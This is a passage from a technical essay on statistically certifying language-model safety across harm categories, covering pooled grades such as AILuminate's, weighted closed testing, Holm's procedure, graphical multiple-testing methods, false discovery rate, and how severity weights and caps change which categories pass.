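If the tester only checks whether the observed average is below 1%, this model passes about 90% of the time with 600 prompts per category. A proper test of the average is stricter, allowing at most 15 violations in the 2,400 prompts, but the model still passes 28% of the time. Under the all-must-pass rule, it would pass about once in four million tests. More data makes the difference larger. With 6,000 prompts per category, the model passes the test of the average more than 99% of the time, which is the correct result for that test because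 the true average is below 1%.

Similarly, the harmful model's score on one slice in Zhang and colleagues' simulation fell by more than the tolerance, but its average score over all 32 slices rose by about 0.077. A developer who looked only at the average would have seen a clear improvement.

Weighting by severity changes how much each category can hide. With $v_s$ for the severity of category $s$ and $\theta_s$ for its violation rate, the weighted average is

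$$\bar{\theta} = \frac{\sum_s v_s \theta_s}{\sum_s v_s}.$$

The severities in the example add up to ten, so weapons makes up 60% of the average. A weapons rate of 3% then gives an average of at least 1.8%, and the model is over the limit. But the average still lets categories compensate for one another. If the other three rates are zero, it stays below 1% as long as the remaining category is below the rate in this table:

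| Harm category | Severity | Rate hidden by the plain average | Rate hidden by the weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1 | 4% | 10% |
| Fraud | 1 | 4% | 10% |
| Self-harm | 2 | 4% | 5% |
| Weapons of mass harm | 6 | 4% | 1.67% |

Treating weapons more strictly means treating hate, fraud and self-harm more loosely, and even the weapons rate can exceed its limit by two-thirds.

A severity-weighted average makes more sense as an estimate of total harm. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring risk as severity multiplied by likelihood, as safety engineers do. But a benchmark average reflects how many prompts the testers wrote for each category, not how often users ask about it. They propose multiplying the share of harmful prompts that a model does not refuse by the share of real conversations on that subject. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, had similar refusal rates for self-harm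 (97.8%) and hate (95.1%), but the adjusted estimates were about 1 per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 per 100,000 for hate.

Pooling also makes rare events easier to study. Drug researchers combine heart attacks, strokes and deaths into one composite endpoint because each may be too rare to study alone, while the total is large enough for a trial of reasonable size. The FDA warns that the combined result can look favourable even when the drug makes one of the more important outcomes worse. It wants researchers to examine each component in every case, and it considers the combined result a fair summary of the overall effect when the components are of reasonably similar importance. A hateful reply and usable instructions for a weapon of mass harm clearly differ too much in importance to meet that condition.

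A tester who cares about total harm can add a limit on the average to the limits on the categories. The proof of the all-must-pass rule covers any list of conditions, so the new one also gets the full 5%. For example, the tester could require every category to be below 1% and the plain average to be below 0.5%. The example model has two violations in 2,400 prompts, which gives a p-value of 0.0005 for the average, and it passes all five tests. (When the categories have different rates, the total varies slightly less than a binomial count, so the binomial test errs on the side of caution.)

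The all-must-pass rule still allows averaging within categories, because each category's failure rate is an average over its prompts. A fraud category might cover phishing, fake invoices, identity theft and investment scams in equal parts. A model that fails on 3% of the phishing prompts and none of the others has a fraud rate of 0.75%, which is within the limit. Merging two categories has the same effect, so a developer who draws the boundaries after seeing the results could hide a failure without changing any labels.

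### AILuminate's overall grade

To score a model on AILuminate, Ghosh and colleagues pool its responses across all twelve categories, calculate the percentage that violate the policy, and convert that percentage into one of five grades.

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses violate the policy |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference score |
| Good | More than 0.5 and less than 1.5 times the reference score |
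| Fair | At least 1.5 and less than 3 times the reference score |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference score |

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, so an unchanged model can later receive a lower grade.

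The overall grade is meant for non-specialists making yes-or-no decisions, so it matters that the grade pools violations across all harm categories. The official test has 12,000 prompts, and a model can earn "Excellent" with twelve violations. All twelve could be responses about indiscriminate weapons, which would be 1.2% of the prompts in that category. If the reference system scored 2%, a model could earn "Very Good" with 120 violations, and if all of these were in the weapons category, they would be 12% of its prompts. The separate grade for weapons would expose the problem in both cases, but a buyer who reads only the overall grade would miss it.

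Pooling makes the overall score more precise. A model with a true violation rate of 0.15% would meet the 0.1% threshold in about 9% of tests with 12,000 prompts, compared with about 56% of tests in a single category with 1,000 prompts. The overall score also stays correct when a violation is counted in the wrong category. This can happen because AILuminate assigns each violation to the category of its prompt, even if a prompt about defamation leads to a response that helps with a crime.

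MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the page that publishes the results, interprets the grades much more weakly. It warns that the tests "only have negative predictive power", and that doing well means only that the testers did not identify critical safety weaknesses. That is hard to reconcile with a grade meant for deciding whether to release a system, because the people who most need a single grade are the least likely to know about the caveat.

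Later versions appear to have kept the grading method. Version 1.1 added French (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025). *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) refers to version 1.4 of the safety benchmark and calculates grades from the same pooled percentage and five bands, for both ordinary prompts and attacks. MLCommons still lists version 1.0 on its main benchmark page, with the same scale.

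MLCommons could offer an all-must-pass verdict using its existing prompts. With a 1% limit and 1,000 prompts per category, the rule would certify a model with at most four violations in each of the twelve categories. The labels would have to be accurate, but the calculation is simple, and a non-specialist could read the result as a yes or no.

### How other schemes combine categories

Other rating schemes also favour a single score. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, describes the original version of its RiskRubric, launched in September 2025, as a formula that combines indicators for transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. The formula produces a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. If it is some kind of average, a good reputation can offset poor safety, which is a stranger trade-off than one between two kinds of harm.

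MLCommons (2026) has announced an assurance programme that will include a "risk label" for decision-makers and non-specialists. The announcement doesn't include a rule for combining the harm categories, so the label could require a pass in every category. That would suit companies that want to show a model is within an acceptable level of risk.

Developers' system cards can be more useful here than a combined grade. A reader who has the rates by category, such as those in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, and the number of prompts behind them can choose a limit, calculate the p-values and apply the all-must-pass rule without the developer's help. The reader can't do this with an overall percentage, because it doesn't show which categories the violations were in.

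No paper seems to have applied closed testing across harm categories yet. *StepCOPS* uses a closed test, but each of its hypotheses concerns a different candidate model, and its scores combine benchmarks for safety, toxicity, truthfulness, refusals and factual accuracy. A strong result on one benchmark can offset a weak result on another before the test begins. Closed testing adds little to a yes-or-no decision about a model, because the all-must-pass rule already limits the risk of a false certification. It is more useful when a model fails overall but a bank, for example, still wants to know whether it is safe on fraud.

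## How weighted closed testing works

When a certificate lists the categories in which a model passed, each listing is a separate claim that could be false. Weighted closed testing lets a tester publish such a list with at most a 5% chance that it contains any false claim.

In *Gain-function optimisation of graphical multiple testing procedures for confirmatory clinical trials*, Spiers, Grayling and colleagues (2026) describe the same need in drug companies, which often want several claims on one drug's label.

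Whether testers need a correction depends on how they choose their claims. A bank that decides before the test to look only at fraud can use the full 5% for that category. The risk of a false claim grows when a developer tests twelve categories and advertises the ones that passed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of misbehaviour in language models, defines a family of tests as one "among which one could have chosen a winner". By that definition, the twelve categories are one family if the developer publishes whichever ones pass.

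The tester also has to fix the family before seeing the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a benchmark for models' tendency to agree with their users, reports corrections under several groupings of the same tests. One result was significant in a narrow family but not in the widest one. The researchers sensibly adopted the narrow family because it matched the claims they were making. But a developer with the same freedom could drop failed categories after seeing the results, which would make the remaining ones easier to certify.

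### The closure principle

In 1976, Ruth Marcus, Eric Peritz and K. Ruben Gabriel published the closure principle, which works with groups of categories. For any group $I$, the intersection hypothesis $H_I$ is that every category in the group is unsafe. The four categories in the example suite form $2^4 - 1 = 15$ groups, including groups of one. For each group, the tester chooses a local test, which can be any test with at most a 5% chance of rejecting $H_I$ when $H_I$ is true.

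The tester then certifies a category only if the local tests reject every intersection hypothesis that contains it:

$$\text{certify } i \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \text{the local test rejects } H_I \text{ for every group } I \text{ that contains } i.$$

Fraud belongs to eight of the fifteen groups, so declaring it safe requires eight rejections. The tests must rule out that fraud alone is unsafe, that fraud and hate are both unsafe, and so on, up to all four categories being unsafe.

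The proof that this controls the family-wise error rate is short. Let $T$ be the group of categories that really are unsafe. Nobody knows which categories these are, but the group exists. If it is empty, no certificate can be false. Otherwise $H_T$ is true, and it contains every unsafe category. To certify any of them, the tester has to reject $H_T$ along the way, so

$$P(\text{at least one false certificate}) \le P(\text{the local test rejects } H_T) \le \alpha.$$

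Of the fifteen tests, only the test of $H_T$ matters for the bound. The others need no multiplicity correction because mistakes in them can't produce a false certificate unless the test of $H_T$ is also wrong.

Any method that controls the family-wise error rate is a special case of a closed test. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025) attributes this result to Eckart Sonnemann (1982). A tester can therefore consider only closed tests without excluding any such method, and choosing a method means choosing its local tests.

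### Sharing out the error level

The simplest local test divides the error level among the members of the group. Each category $i$ gets a positive testing weight $w_i$, fixed in advance. The weighted Bonferroni test rejects $H_I$ if at least one category in the group has a p-value within its share:

$$p_i \le \frac{w_i}{\sum_{k \in I} w_k}\,\alpha \qquad \text{for some } i \in I.$$

If every category in the group is unsafe, each category's chance of falling below the threshold is at most its share of $\alpha$. The chance that at least one category falls below it is never more than the sum of these chances, which is at most $\alpha$ because the shares add up to $\alpha$. This holds however the categories' results are related, so the test is valid even when that relationship is unknown.

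With equal weights and the p-values of the example suite, the eight tests for self-harm look like this:

| Group assumed to be unsafe | Number of groups | Level per category | Smallest p-value | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm alone | 1 | 5% | 0.0170 | Yes |
| Self-harm and weapons | 1 | 2.5% | 0.0170 | Yes |
| Self-harm with hate or with fraud | 2 | 2.5% | 0.0024 | Yes |
| Self-harm with any two others | 3 | 1.67% | 0.0024 | Yes |
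| All four categories | 1 | 1.25% | 0.0024 | Yes |

Weighted closed testing certifies the model for self-harm, which a plain four-way split of the 5% did not. The results for hate and fraud are clean enough to reject every group that includes either category, so the self-harm p-value only has to meet the thresholds for the two remaining groups that include self-harm, which are 2.5% and 5%.

Unequal weights shift the thresholds. A tester who mainly serves banks might give fraud a weight of 3 and the other categories a weight of 1 each. In the test of all four, fraud then gets half the error level, or 2.5%, and the others get 0.83% each. Suppose that each category had produced one violation, for a p-value of 0.0170 everywhere. With equal weights the tester could certify nothing, since no p-value reaches 1.25%. With the bank's weights, fraud passes. (A larger weight makes a category easier to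 certify, which is one reason not to copy severities into the weights without further thought.)

### From 4,095 tests to twelve steps

Twelve categories form 4,095 groups, and each category belongs to 2,048 of them. Writing out all those tests would be tedious and would make the certificate hard to audit. Sture Holm's procedure from 1979 gives exactly the same answers as the closed weighted Bonferroni test in at most twelve steps:

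1. Share the error level among all the categories in proportion to their weights.
2. Certify a category whose p-value is within its share. If there is none, stop.
3. Share the full error level again among the categories that are left, and return to step 2.

If $R$ is the group of categories not yet certified, step 2 certifies category $i$ when

$$p_i \le \frac{w_i}{\sum_{k \in R} w_k}\,\alpha.$$

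The shortcut depends on monotonicity, meaning that a category's share never shrinks when other categories leave the group. Proportional shares are monotonic because removing a category only reduces the denominator. So if fraud's p-value is no larger than its share when all twelve categories are present, the same is true in every smaller group that contains fraud. One comparison therefore rejects all 2,048 groups that contain fraud, and fraud is certified.

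The other 2,047 groups contain only the remaining eleven categories, and the tester repeats the argument on those. A second certificate covers another 1,024 groups. Eventually the tester may reach a group in which no category is within its share. The weighted Bonferroni test then fails to reject that group's intersection hypothesis, so none of the group's categories can be certified and the tester doesn't need to check the smaller groups.

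Monotonicity also guarantees consonance, which means that whenever the closed test rejects an intersection hypothesis, it also rejects at least one of the single hypotheses in it. Bretz, Posch and colleagues (2011), in *Graphical approaches for multiple comparison procedures*, credit this result to Hommel and two of the paper's co-authors and note that it reduces $2^m - 1$ tests to $m$ steps. A tester who only wants to name the safe categories has another reason to prefer a consonant procedure. *The Bottom-Up Approach for Powerful Testing with FWER Control* (2025) explains that any procedure without this property is inadmissible, meaning that another procedure with the same error guarantee rejects in all the same cases and in some others.

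In the four-category example with equal weights, every p-value is below its Holm threshold. Hate (0.0024) is below 0.0125, fraud (0.0024) is below 0.0167, self-harm (0.0170) is below 0.025, and weapons (0.0170) is below 0.05. Holm's procedure therefore certifies all four categories, with the same data and the same 5% guarantee as the plain four-way split.

A tester can also publish adjusted p-values, which a reader compares directly with the overall error level. *Adjusted inference for multiple testing procedure in group sequential designs* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the adjusted p-value of a hypothesis in a closed test as the largest p-value of any intersection hypothesis that contains it. Here the adjusted values are 0.0096 for hate and fraud and 0.034 for self-harm and weapons. A reader who accepts at most a 1% chance of any false certificate would therefore keep only the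 certificates for hate and fraud.

The gain is visible at the scale of a real suite as well. With AILuminate's 1,000 prompts in each of twelve categories, a limit of 1% and equal weights, the number of violations that a category may have depends on how many categories are still waiting:

| Categories not yet certified | Most violations that still earn a certificate |
|---|---|
| 12 to 5 | 2 |
| 4 to 2 | 3 |
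| 1 | 4 |

A plain twelve-way split would allow two violations in each category. If a model had two violations in each of eight categories, three in each of another three, and four in the last, Holm's procedure would certify all twelve categories, while the plain split would certify only eight.

### A model that passes as a whole but not by name

Certifying individual categories still requires more evidence than reaching a single verdict on the whole model. If each of the four categories had produced one violation in 600 prompts, the all-must-pass rule would certify the model, but Holm's procedure with equal weights would certify none of the categories.

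These results are consistent, even though a pass for the whole model implies that fraud is safe. Holm's procedure sets a stricter threshold from the start because it lets a tester certify fraud even after weapons has failed, which the all-must-pass rule does not allow.

If a tester tries the all-must-pass rule first and uses Holm's procedure only when the model fails, the chance of a false certificate can reach 7.5% for two unsafe categories exactly at their limits. The chance stays within 5% if the categories' results are independent, but neither method needs that assumption on its own. It is safer to decide before the test which kind of claim the certificate will make.

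The extra burden is justified when the model is likely to fail in at least one category. In the original example, a second weapons violation makes the model fail as a whole, but Holm's procedure still certifies it for hate, fraud and self-harm, so a bank that asked about fraud can learn that the model passed in that category.

### Drawing the procedure as a graph

In 2009, Bretz and colleagues and Burman and colleagues independently showed how to draw such procedures as graphs. Each hypothesis is a node with its own part of the error level. When the tester rejects hypothesis $i$ and so certifies that category, a fraction $g_{ij}$ of its level passes along the arrow from $i$ to $j$. The levels add up to at most $\alpha$, and the fractions leaving any node add up to at most 1.

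After certifying category $r$, the tester removes its node, passes on its level and redraws the arrows. Le, Yi and He (2026), in *graphMTP*, state the two updates as

$$\alpha_j' = \alpha_j + \alpha_r\, g_{rj}, \qquad g_{ij}' = \frac{g_{ij} + g_{ir}\,g_{rj}}{1 - g_{ir}\,g_{ri}}.$$

The second formula reconnects the nodes that were linked through $r$. Its numerator adds the fraction passed directly from $i$ to $j$ to the fraction passed through $r$. Dividing by the denominator redistributes the fraction that would have gone from $i$ to $r$ and straight back to $i$. If that returning fraction is one, the denominator is zero and the new fraction is set to zero.

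Holm's procedure with four equal weights starts with 1.25% on each node and arrows of one third between all of them. Certifying the hate category raises the level of each of the others to $1.25\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1.25\% = 1.67\%$. The new arrows are $(\tfrac13 + \tfrac19)/(1 - \tfrac19) = \tfrac12$, so the next category certified will pass half its level to each of the two that remain. If several categories are within their levels at once, the tester can certify them in any order, and Bretz and colleagues note that the final decisions will be identical.

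The guarantee holds for any such graph, no matter how the categories' results depend on one another. Until the tester first certifies an unsafe category, all the unsafe categories are still in the graph. By monotonicity, each one's level is at most what it would be if only the unsafe categories were left. Those levels add up to at most $\alpha$, so the chance that any unsafe category passes is also at most $\alpha$.

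In a fixed-sequence procedure, the whole 5% starts on one node and a single arrow leads from each category to the next. Every category is tested at the full 5% until one fails, and then testing stops. A fallback procedure also has an order, but it puts some of the level on every node at the start, so a failure doesn't end the test. For the example suite, the tester might use the order weapons, self-harm, fraud, hate, with 2% on weapons and 1% on each of the others. These are the resulting certificates for the original data and for the version with a second weapons violation:

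| Procedure | One weapons violation | Two weapons violations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain four-way split | Hate, fraud | Hate, fraud |
| Holm, equal weights | All four | Hate, fraud, self-harm |
| Fixed sequence, weapons first | All four | None |
| Fixed sequence, weapons last | All four | Hate, fraud, self-harm |
| Fallback, weapons first | All four | Hate, fraud |

If weapons comes first in the fixed sequence and fails, hate and fraud can't be certified, even though neither had a single violation. Spiers and colleagues warn of the same problem in drug trials, where a badly chosen order can end testing before it gets to a hypothesis with a small p-value. They add that companies then feel pressure to test the claims most likely to succeed first, instead of the most valuable ones.

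The fallback procedure fails to pass self-harm because it recycles significance level only to later categories. Fraud and hate pass, but their 2% ends up on hate, which has no outgoing arrow. An arrow from hate back to self-harm would raise self-harm's level from 1% to 3%, which exceeds its p-value of 0.0170, so it would pass too. Small changes to a graph can therefore change which categories pass, and the tester has to make them before seeing the data.

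A graph can also include stricter versions of the same claim. Bretz and colleagues describe a drug trial in which a secondary hypothesis starts with no error level and receives some only after the primary hypothesis for the same dose has been rejected. A safety tester could test the fraud category in the same way, with a first node for a limit of 1% and a second for 0.6%. A bank would learn whether fraud meets the stricter limit without the tester setting aside any error level for it at the start.

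Spiers and colleagues propose choosing the graph based on what each set of successful claims would be worth. In their osteoporosis example, a drug earns nothing unless it reduces spine fractures. If it does, approval is worth $100 million a year, and claims about hip fractures and bone density add $25 million each. A computer searches for the graph with the highest expected value, given the effects that the company considers plausible. A bank's priorities are similar, because certifying a model as safe on hate is of little use to the bank if the model has failed on fraud.

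The method is attractive for a safety suite because the family-wise guarantee holds for every graph in the search, even if the assumptions about plausible effects are wrong. But the result depends on who sets the values. A developer would choose a graph that maximises the commercial value of its certificates, while a certifier might prefer one that gives users information about the categories they ask about most.

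### Two ways to order a weighted Holm test

Two versions of Holm's procedure are in use, and they can disagree when the weights are unequal. *Weighted Holm Procedures* (Li and Guo, 2026) compares them. Holm's version tests the hypotheses in order of their weighted p-values, $p_i / w_i$. Benjamini and Hochberg proposed an alternative in 1997 that tests them in order of their raw p-values and uses the weights only to set the thresholds. Some people consider the alternative more objective because the weights don't affect the order.

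Li and Guo give an example with three hypotheses that have weights of 1, 2 and 3 and p-values of 0.01, 0.014 and 0.3, tested at an error level of 5%. The alternative starts with the smallest p-value, 0.01. This is above its share of the error level, which is one sixth of 5%, or 0.0083, so the procedure stops without rejecting any hypothesis. Holm's version divides the p-values by the weights to get 0.01, 0.007 and 0.1, so it starts with the second hypothesis and rejects it, because 0.014 is below its share of 0.0167. The first hypothesis then has a share of one quarter of 5%, or 0.0125, so its p-value of 0.01 is low enough to reject it too, but the third hypothesis is not rejected.

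Both versions are closed tests, but they use different local tests. In the alternative, the local test for a group checks only the category with the smallest p-value, even if another category's p-value is well within its own share. The weighted Bonferroni test checks every category in the group. It rejects whenever the alternative's test does, and sometimes when the alternative's test does not, so Holm's version certifies every category that the alternative certifies.

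Under the alternative, a lower p-value for one hypothesis can also prevent the rejection of another. In the example, the procedure would have rejected the second hypothesis if the first p-value had been 0.015 instead of 0.01, because the second hypothesis would then have come first in the order. In a safety suite, fewer violations on fraud could therefore make a model lose its certificate for self-harm, which would be hard to defend to a developer. Holm's version avoids this because lowering a p-value never reduces the number of rejections.

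Li and Guo reanalyse a diabetes trial with six hypotheses and weights from 1 to 6. Holm's version rejects four of the hypotheses, and the alternative rejects two. Li and Guo also prove that none of the critical values in Holm's version could be raised without breaking the family-wise guarantee for some pattern of dependence. In practice, it is therefore better to order hypotheses by weighted p-values, as Holm's version does.

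Unequal weights do not always help. Li and Guo simulated 5, 10 and 15 hypotheses, with 5,000 trials for each setting. When they gave larger weights to the false hypotheses, both weighted procedures made more correct rejections than the unweighted Holm procedure. When the weights were random and unrelated to the truth, the unweighted procedure did better, although the weighted Holm procedure did only slightly worse. In safety testing, the false hypotheses are those for categories that are actually safe. Unequal weights therefore produce more certificates only if they favour the categories in which the model is likely to do well. Equal weights are a reasonable choice for a tester who does not know which categories those are and has no particular user in mind.

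### Counting safe categories without naming them

Closed testing rejects hypotheses about groups of categories as well as single categories, but testers usually discard the group results. *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011) uses them to calculate a lower bound on how many hypotheses in a group are false. For a safety suite, this bound is a minimum number of safe categories.

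Take any group of categories $R$ and find the largest group inside it whose intersection hypothesis the closed test has not rejected. If that group has $t(R)$ members, then with 95% confidence

$$\text{number of safe categories in } R \;\ge\; |R| - t(R).$$

The proof reuses the argument for the closure principle. With probability at least 95%, the local test doesn't reject $H_T$, the hypothesis for the group $T$ of all truly unsafe categories. In that case, the closed test can't reject the hypothesis for the unsafe categories in $R$, because they are part of $T$. Therefore $R$ contains at most $t(R)$ unsafe categories. The same event makes the bounds hold for all possible groups at once, so a reader may choose the group after seeing the results.

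With Holm's procedure, the bound gives no new information, because consonance makes it equal to the number of categories already certified individually. Local tests that pool evidence across a group can give a higher bound. Fisher's combination test, which needs independent p-values, rejects $H_I$ when $-2\sum_{i \in I} \ln p_i$ is too large for a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per category.

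Suppose each of the four categories has two violations in 600 prompts. Every p-value is 0.061, so no category can be certified even at the full 5% level. But the Fisher statistic for any two categories is 11.2, above the critical value of 9.5, and the tests of three and four categories also reject. Because the largest group not rejected has one member, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at least three of the four categories are within their limits, but cannot identify any of them.

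Pooled tests can do worse than Holm's procedure. If hate had no violations and the other three categories had so many that their p-values were close to 1, Fisher's test would fail to reject the hypothesis that all four are unsafe. Hate would then not be certified, though it would easily be certified under Holm's procedure. *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) calls it a paradox that more powerful tests of groups don't necessarily lead to more powerful tests of their members, though they do help when the aim is to count false hypotheses.

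A count is of limited use on a certificate. The bank can't act on knowing that at least three of four categories are safe, when the exception might be weapons. A count is more useful when the categories are closely related. Goeman and Solari analyse sixteen possible side effects of a drug, with p-values from 0.02 to 0.50. None is significant after standard corrections. But the closed test shows with 95% confidence that at least one of the three side effects concerning the digestive tract is real, assuming that the p-values are independent. It also shows that at least five of the ten side effects with the smallest p-values are real.

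These null hypotheses are that the drug has no such effect, so rejecting one is evidence of harm. A safety team could use the same analysis if its null hypotheses are that the model is safe. If phishing, fake invoices and identity theft each show a worrying number of violations, but not enough to flag any of them individually, the team may still be able to establish that something is wrong with how the model handles fraud.

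### The false discovery rate

The false discovery rate (FDR) is a weaker promise that researchers often use when they test many hypotheses. It is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. With $V$ for the number of false certificates and $C$ for the total number of certificates, controlling it at 5% means

$$E\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(C, 1)}\right] \le 5\%.$$

If every category is unsafe, every certificate is false, so the share of false certificates is 0 if no certificate is issued and 1 otherwise. The FDR then equals the family-wise error rate, as *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* notes. When some categories are safe, controlling the FDR is less strict than controlling the family-wise error rate, because correct certificates lower the share that are false.

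Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure is the usual way to control the false discovery rate (FDR). With $m$ categories, the tester finds the largest number $k$ for which at least $k$ categories have p-values of $k\alpha/m$ or less, and certifies those categories. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 5%, that six of twelve categories are so safe that they always pass, that the other six are exactly at their limits, and that the p-values are independent and continuous. The FDR is then 2.5%, but the chance of at least one false certificate is about 16%, compared with 4.9% under Holm's procedure.

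Developers can also exploit the dilution by having easy categories added. Suppose a suite has two categories, both difficult, with p-values of 0.03 for fraud and 0.9 for weapons. Neither passes at an FDR of 5%, because fraud would need a p-value of 0.025 or less. If the developer persuades the tester to add ten categories in which no model misbehaves, fraud's threshold rises to eleven twelfths of 0.05, or about 0.046, and it passes. Under Holm's procedure, fraud's threshold would stay at 0.025.

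Readers rarely use the whole list either. For example, a marketing department might quote only the three most impressive certificates. Goeman and Solari point out that when someone selects a few results from a list with a controlled FDR, the FDR among the selected results may be higher. The family-wise guarantee still holds after any such selection, because if the full list has no false certificates, neither does any part of it.

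Robertson, Wason and Bretz (2020), in *Graphical approaches for the control of generalised error rates*, add that the actual share of false rejections can be far from its expected value, which matters when there are fewer than about a hundred hypotheses. They consider limiting the chance that this share is high, and limiting the chance of making $k$ or more false rejections. The second limit is poorly suited to a safety certificate. With $k = 2$, one of their methods runs an ordinary family-wise procedure and then allows one more rejection, regardless of its p-value. The limit still holds because the extra rejection can add only one error, but a tester could use it to certify the model as safe in the weapons category with no evidence.

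The family-wise error rate is therefore the right error rate to control for a published certificate with a dozen categories. People will rely on single entries, often without testing the model again, and an error in one category is just as harmful however many of the others are correct.

The FDR is better suited to findings that someone will check. Robertson and colleagues cite advice from Westfall and Bretz to test a drug's serious and known side effects without correcting for multiplicity, and to consider the FDR for the many other side effects that a trial records. A team that monitors a deployed model across hundreds of topics could similarly investigate any sign of trouble on weapons and accept that about one in twenty flags on the other topics may be false alarms.

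Testers may not always have to choose in advance between controlling the FDR and controlling the family-wise error rate. Xu and colleagues extend the closure principle to the FDR using e-values, measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Their method lets a researcher switch from the FDR to the family-wise error rate after seeing the data, if the evidence is strong enough. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (2026) uses the same principle to obtain a version of the 1995 procedure that never makes fewer rejections and sometimes makes more. A developer could screen hundreds of narrow topics under the FDR and publish named certificates only for a group that also meets the stricter family-wise standard.

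## Where severity should enter the test

When the null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe, giving a severe harm more weight makes its test more lenient, even though it sounds stricter. The category gets a larger share of the error level, which makes it easier to certify as safe.

The example suite gives hate and fraud a severity of 1, self-harm 2 and weapons 6. If a tester divides the 5% error level in those proportions, weapons gets 3% and hate gets 0.5%, which makes weapons easier to certify than hate even though it is the more severe harm. With a 1% limit on the violation rate, certifying weapons takes 349 clean prompts and certifying hate takes 528. One violation in 600 prompts gives a p-value of 0.0170, which is low enough to certify weapons but not hate.

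Under the safe null, the same weights do what people expect, because rejecting that hypothesis flags a harm. This table shows the weapons category with 600 prompts, before any recycling:

| How the tester divides the 5% | Level for weapons | Most violations that still certify | Fewest violations that flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to severity | 3% | 1 | 12 |
| Equally | 1.25% | 0 | 13 |
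| In inverse proportion to severity | 0.31% | 0 | 15 |

If the true weapons rate is 2%, which is twice the limit, the test flags it 54% of the time with severity weights, 42% with equal weights and 23% with inverse weights. A team that both monitors a deployed model and issues safety certificates therefore needs two sets of weights. If it uses severity weights for both, its certificates will be too lenient about weapons.

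### Inverse weights and recycling

The obvious fix is to divide by severity instead of multiplying by it. The weights become 1 for hate, 1 for fraud, 1/2 for self-harm and 1/6 for weapons, which gives starting levels of 0.01875, 0.01875, 0.009375 and 0.003125. Severity times error level is now 0.01875 in every category. If all four categories are exactly at their limits, these products sum to 0.075, compared with 0.21 when weights are proportional to severity.

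At a level of 0.003125, weapons passes with no violations (p = 0.0024) and fails with one (p = 0.0170). But this is only the starting level, and the weighted Holm procedure recycles the level of every category it certifies. With the original data, it runs like this:

| Step | Hate | Fraud | Self-harm | Weapons | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01875 | 0.01875 | 0.009375 | 0.003125 | Hate (p = 0.0024) |
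| 2 | – | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.005 | Fraud (p = 0.0024) |
| 3 | – | – | 0.0375 | 0.0125 | Self-harm (p = 0.0170) |
| 4 | – | – | – | 0.05 | Weapons (p = 0.0170) |

By the last step, the model's good results on hate, fraud and self-harm have raised the weapons level to sixteen times its starting value. The weapons test is therefore more lenient, and the category passes despite its violation.

The family-wise guarantee still holds. It limits the chance of any false certificate, and a false weapons certificate counts the same as a false hate certificate. Holm's procedure always tests the last remaining category at the full 5%, whatever its weight. With these data, the test certifies all four categories under severity weights, equal weights or inverse weights.

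### Capping the level of a severe category

To keep the weapons test strict, the tester has to stop recycled error from reaching it. In a closed test, the tester does this by fixing the weapons level at 0.003125 in every intersection hypothesis that includes weapons, even the one that contains only weapons. The other categories in those intersections share the remaining 0.046875 in proportion to their weights. Once weapons has passed, they share the full 0.05. On a graph, the tester deletes every arrow that leads to weapons.

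The proof that this controls the family-wise error rate needs only one change from the uncapped case. Let $a_i(I)$ be the level of category $i$ in group $I$. As before, a false certificate requires the tester to reject the intersection hypothesis for $T$, the group of categories that really are unsafe, so

$$P(\text{any false certificate}) \le \sum_{i \in T} P\big(p_i \le a_i(T)\big) \le \sum_{i \in T} a_i(T) \le \alpha.$$

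The proof requires the levels in each group to add up to *at most* $\alpha$, so it still holds when some of the error level is unused. The step-by-step shortcut also remains valid, because no category's level shrinks when another category leaves the group.

The cap adds a second guarantee. To certify weapons, the tester must also reject the hypothesis that weapons alone is unsafe, and the level for that test is 0.003125. The chance of falsely certifying weapons is therefore at most 0.3125%, however well the model does elsewhere. The next table assumes that weapons is the only unsafe category and that the other three are certain to pass:

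| Procedure | Weapons level at the start | Weapons level at the end | Severity × final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holm, severity weights | 3% | 5% | 0.30 |
| Holm, equal weights | 1.25% | 5% | 0.30 |
| Holm, inverse weights | 0.31% | 5% | 0.30 |
| Inverse weights with a cap | 0.31% | 0.31% | 0.019 |

With the original data, the capped procedure certifies hate, fraud and self-harm but not weapons. It would have certified weapons too if the model had produced no weapons violations.

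This strictness makes a safe model more likely to fail. If its true weapons rate is 0.1%, it has an 88% chance of at most one violation in 600 prompts, but only a 55% chance of none. To bring the chance of passing back to at least 88%, the tester needs 982 weapons prompts, which allow two violations and give a 92% chance of passing. If the whole suite has to stay within 2,400 prompts, the other categories can have about 472 each. That is one too few to certify a category with a violation, even at the full 5% level, so each of them would need to have no violations. A category with a true rate of 0.1% has a 62% chance of meeting that requirement.

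The cap can be higher than the starting level. One natural choice is 5% divided by the category's severity, which gives 5% for hate and fraud, 2.5% for self-harm and 0.83% for weapons. Severity times the chance of a false certificate is then at most 0.05 in every category. With one violation, self-harm still passes and weapons still fails, but restoring the power takes far fewer prompts. Once hate and fraud have passed, 682 weapons prompts are enough to allow one violation, and the safe model passes 85% of the time. This looser cap seems the better choice unless the tester has a particular reason for the lower figure.

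When the whole model gets a single verdict, the all-must-pass rule allows a different error level for each category, such as 5% for hate and 0.83% for weapons. A model that is unsafe on weapons then passes at most 0.83% of the time, because it must pass the weapons test to pass overall. Making that test stricter doesn't require making any other test more lenient.

### What limits, error levels and prompts each buy

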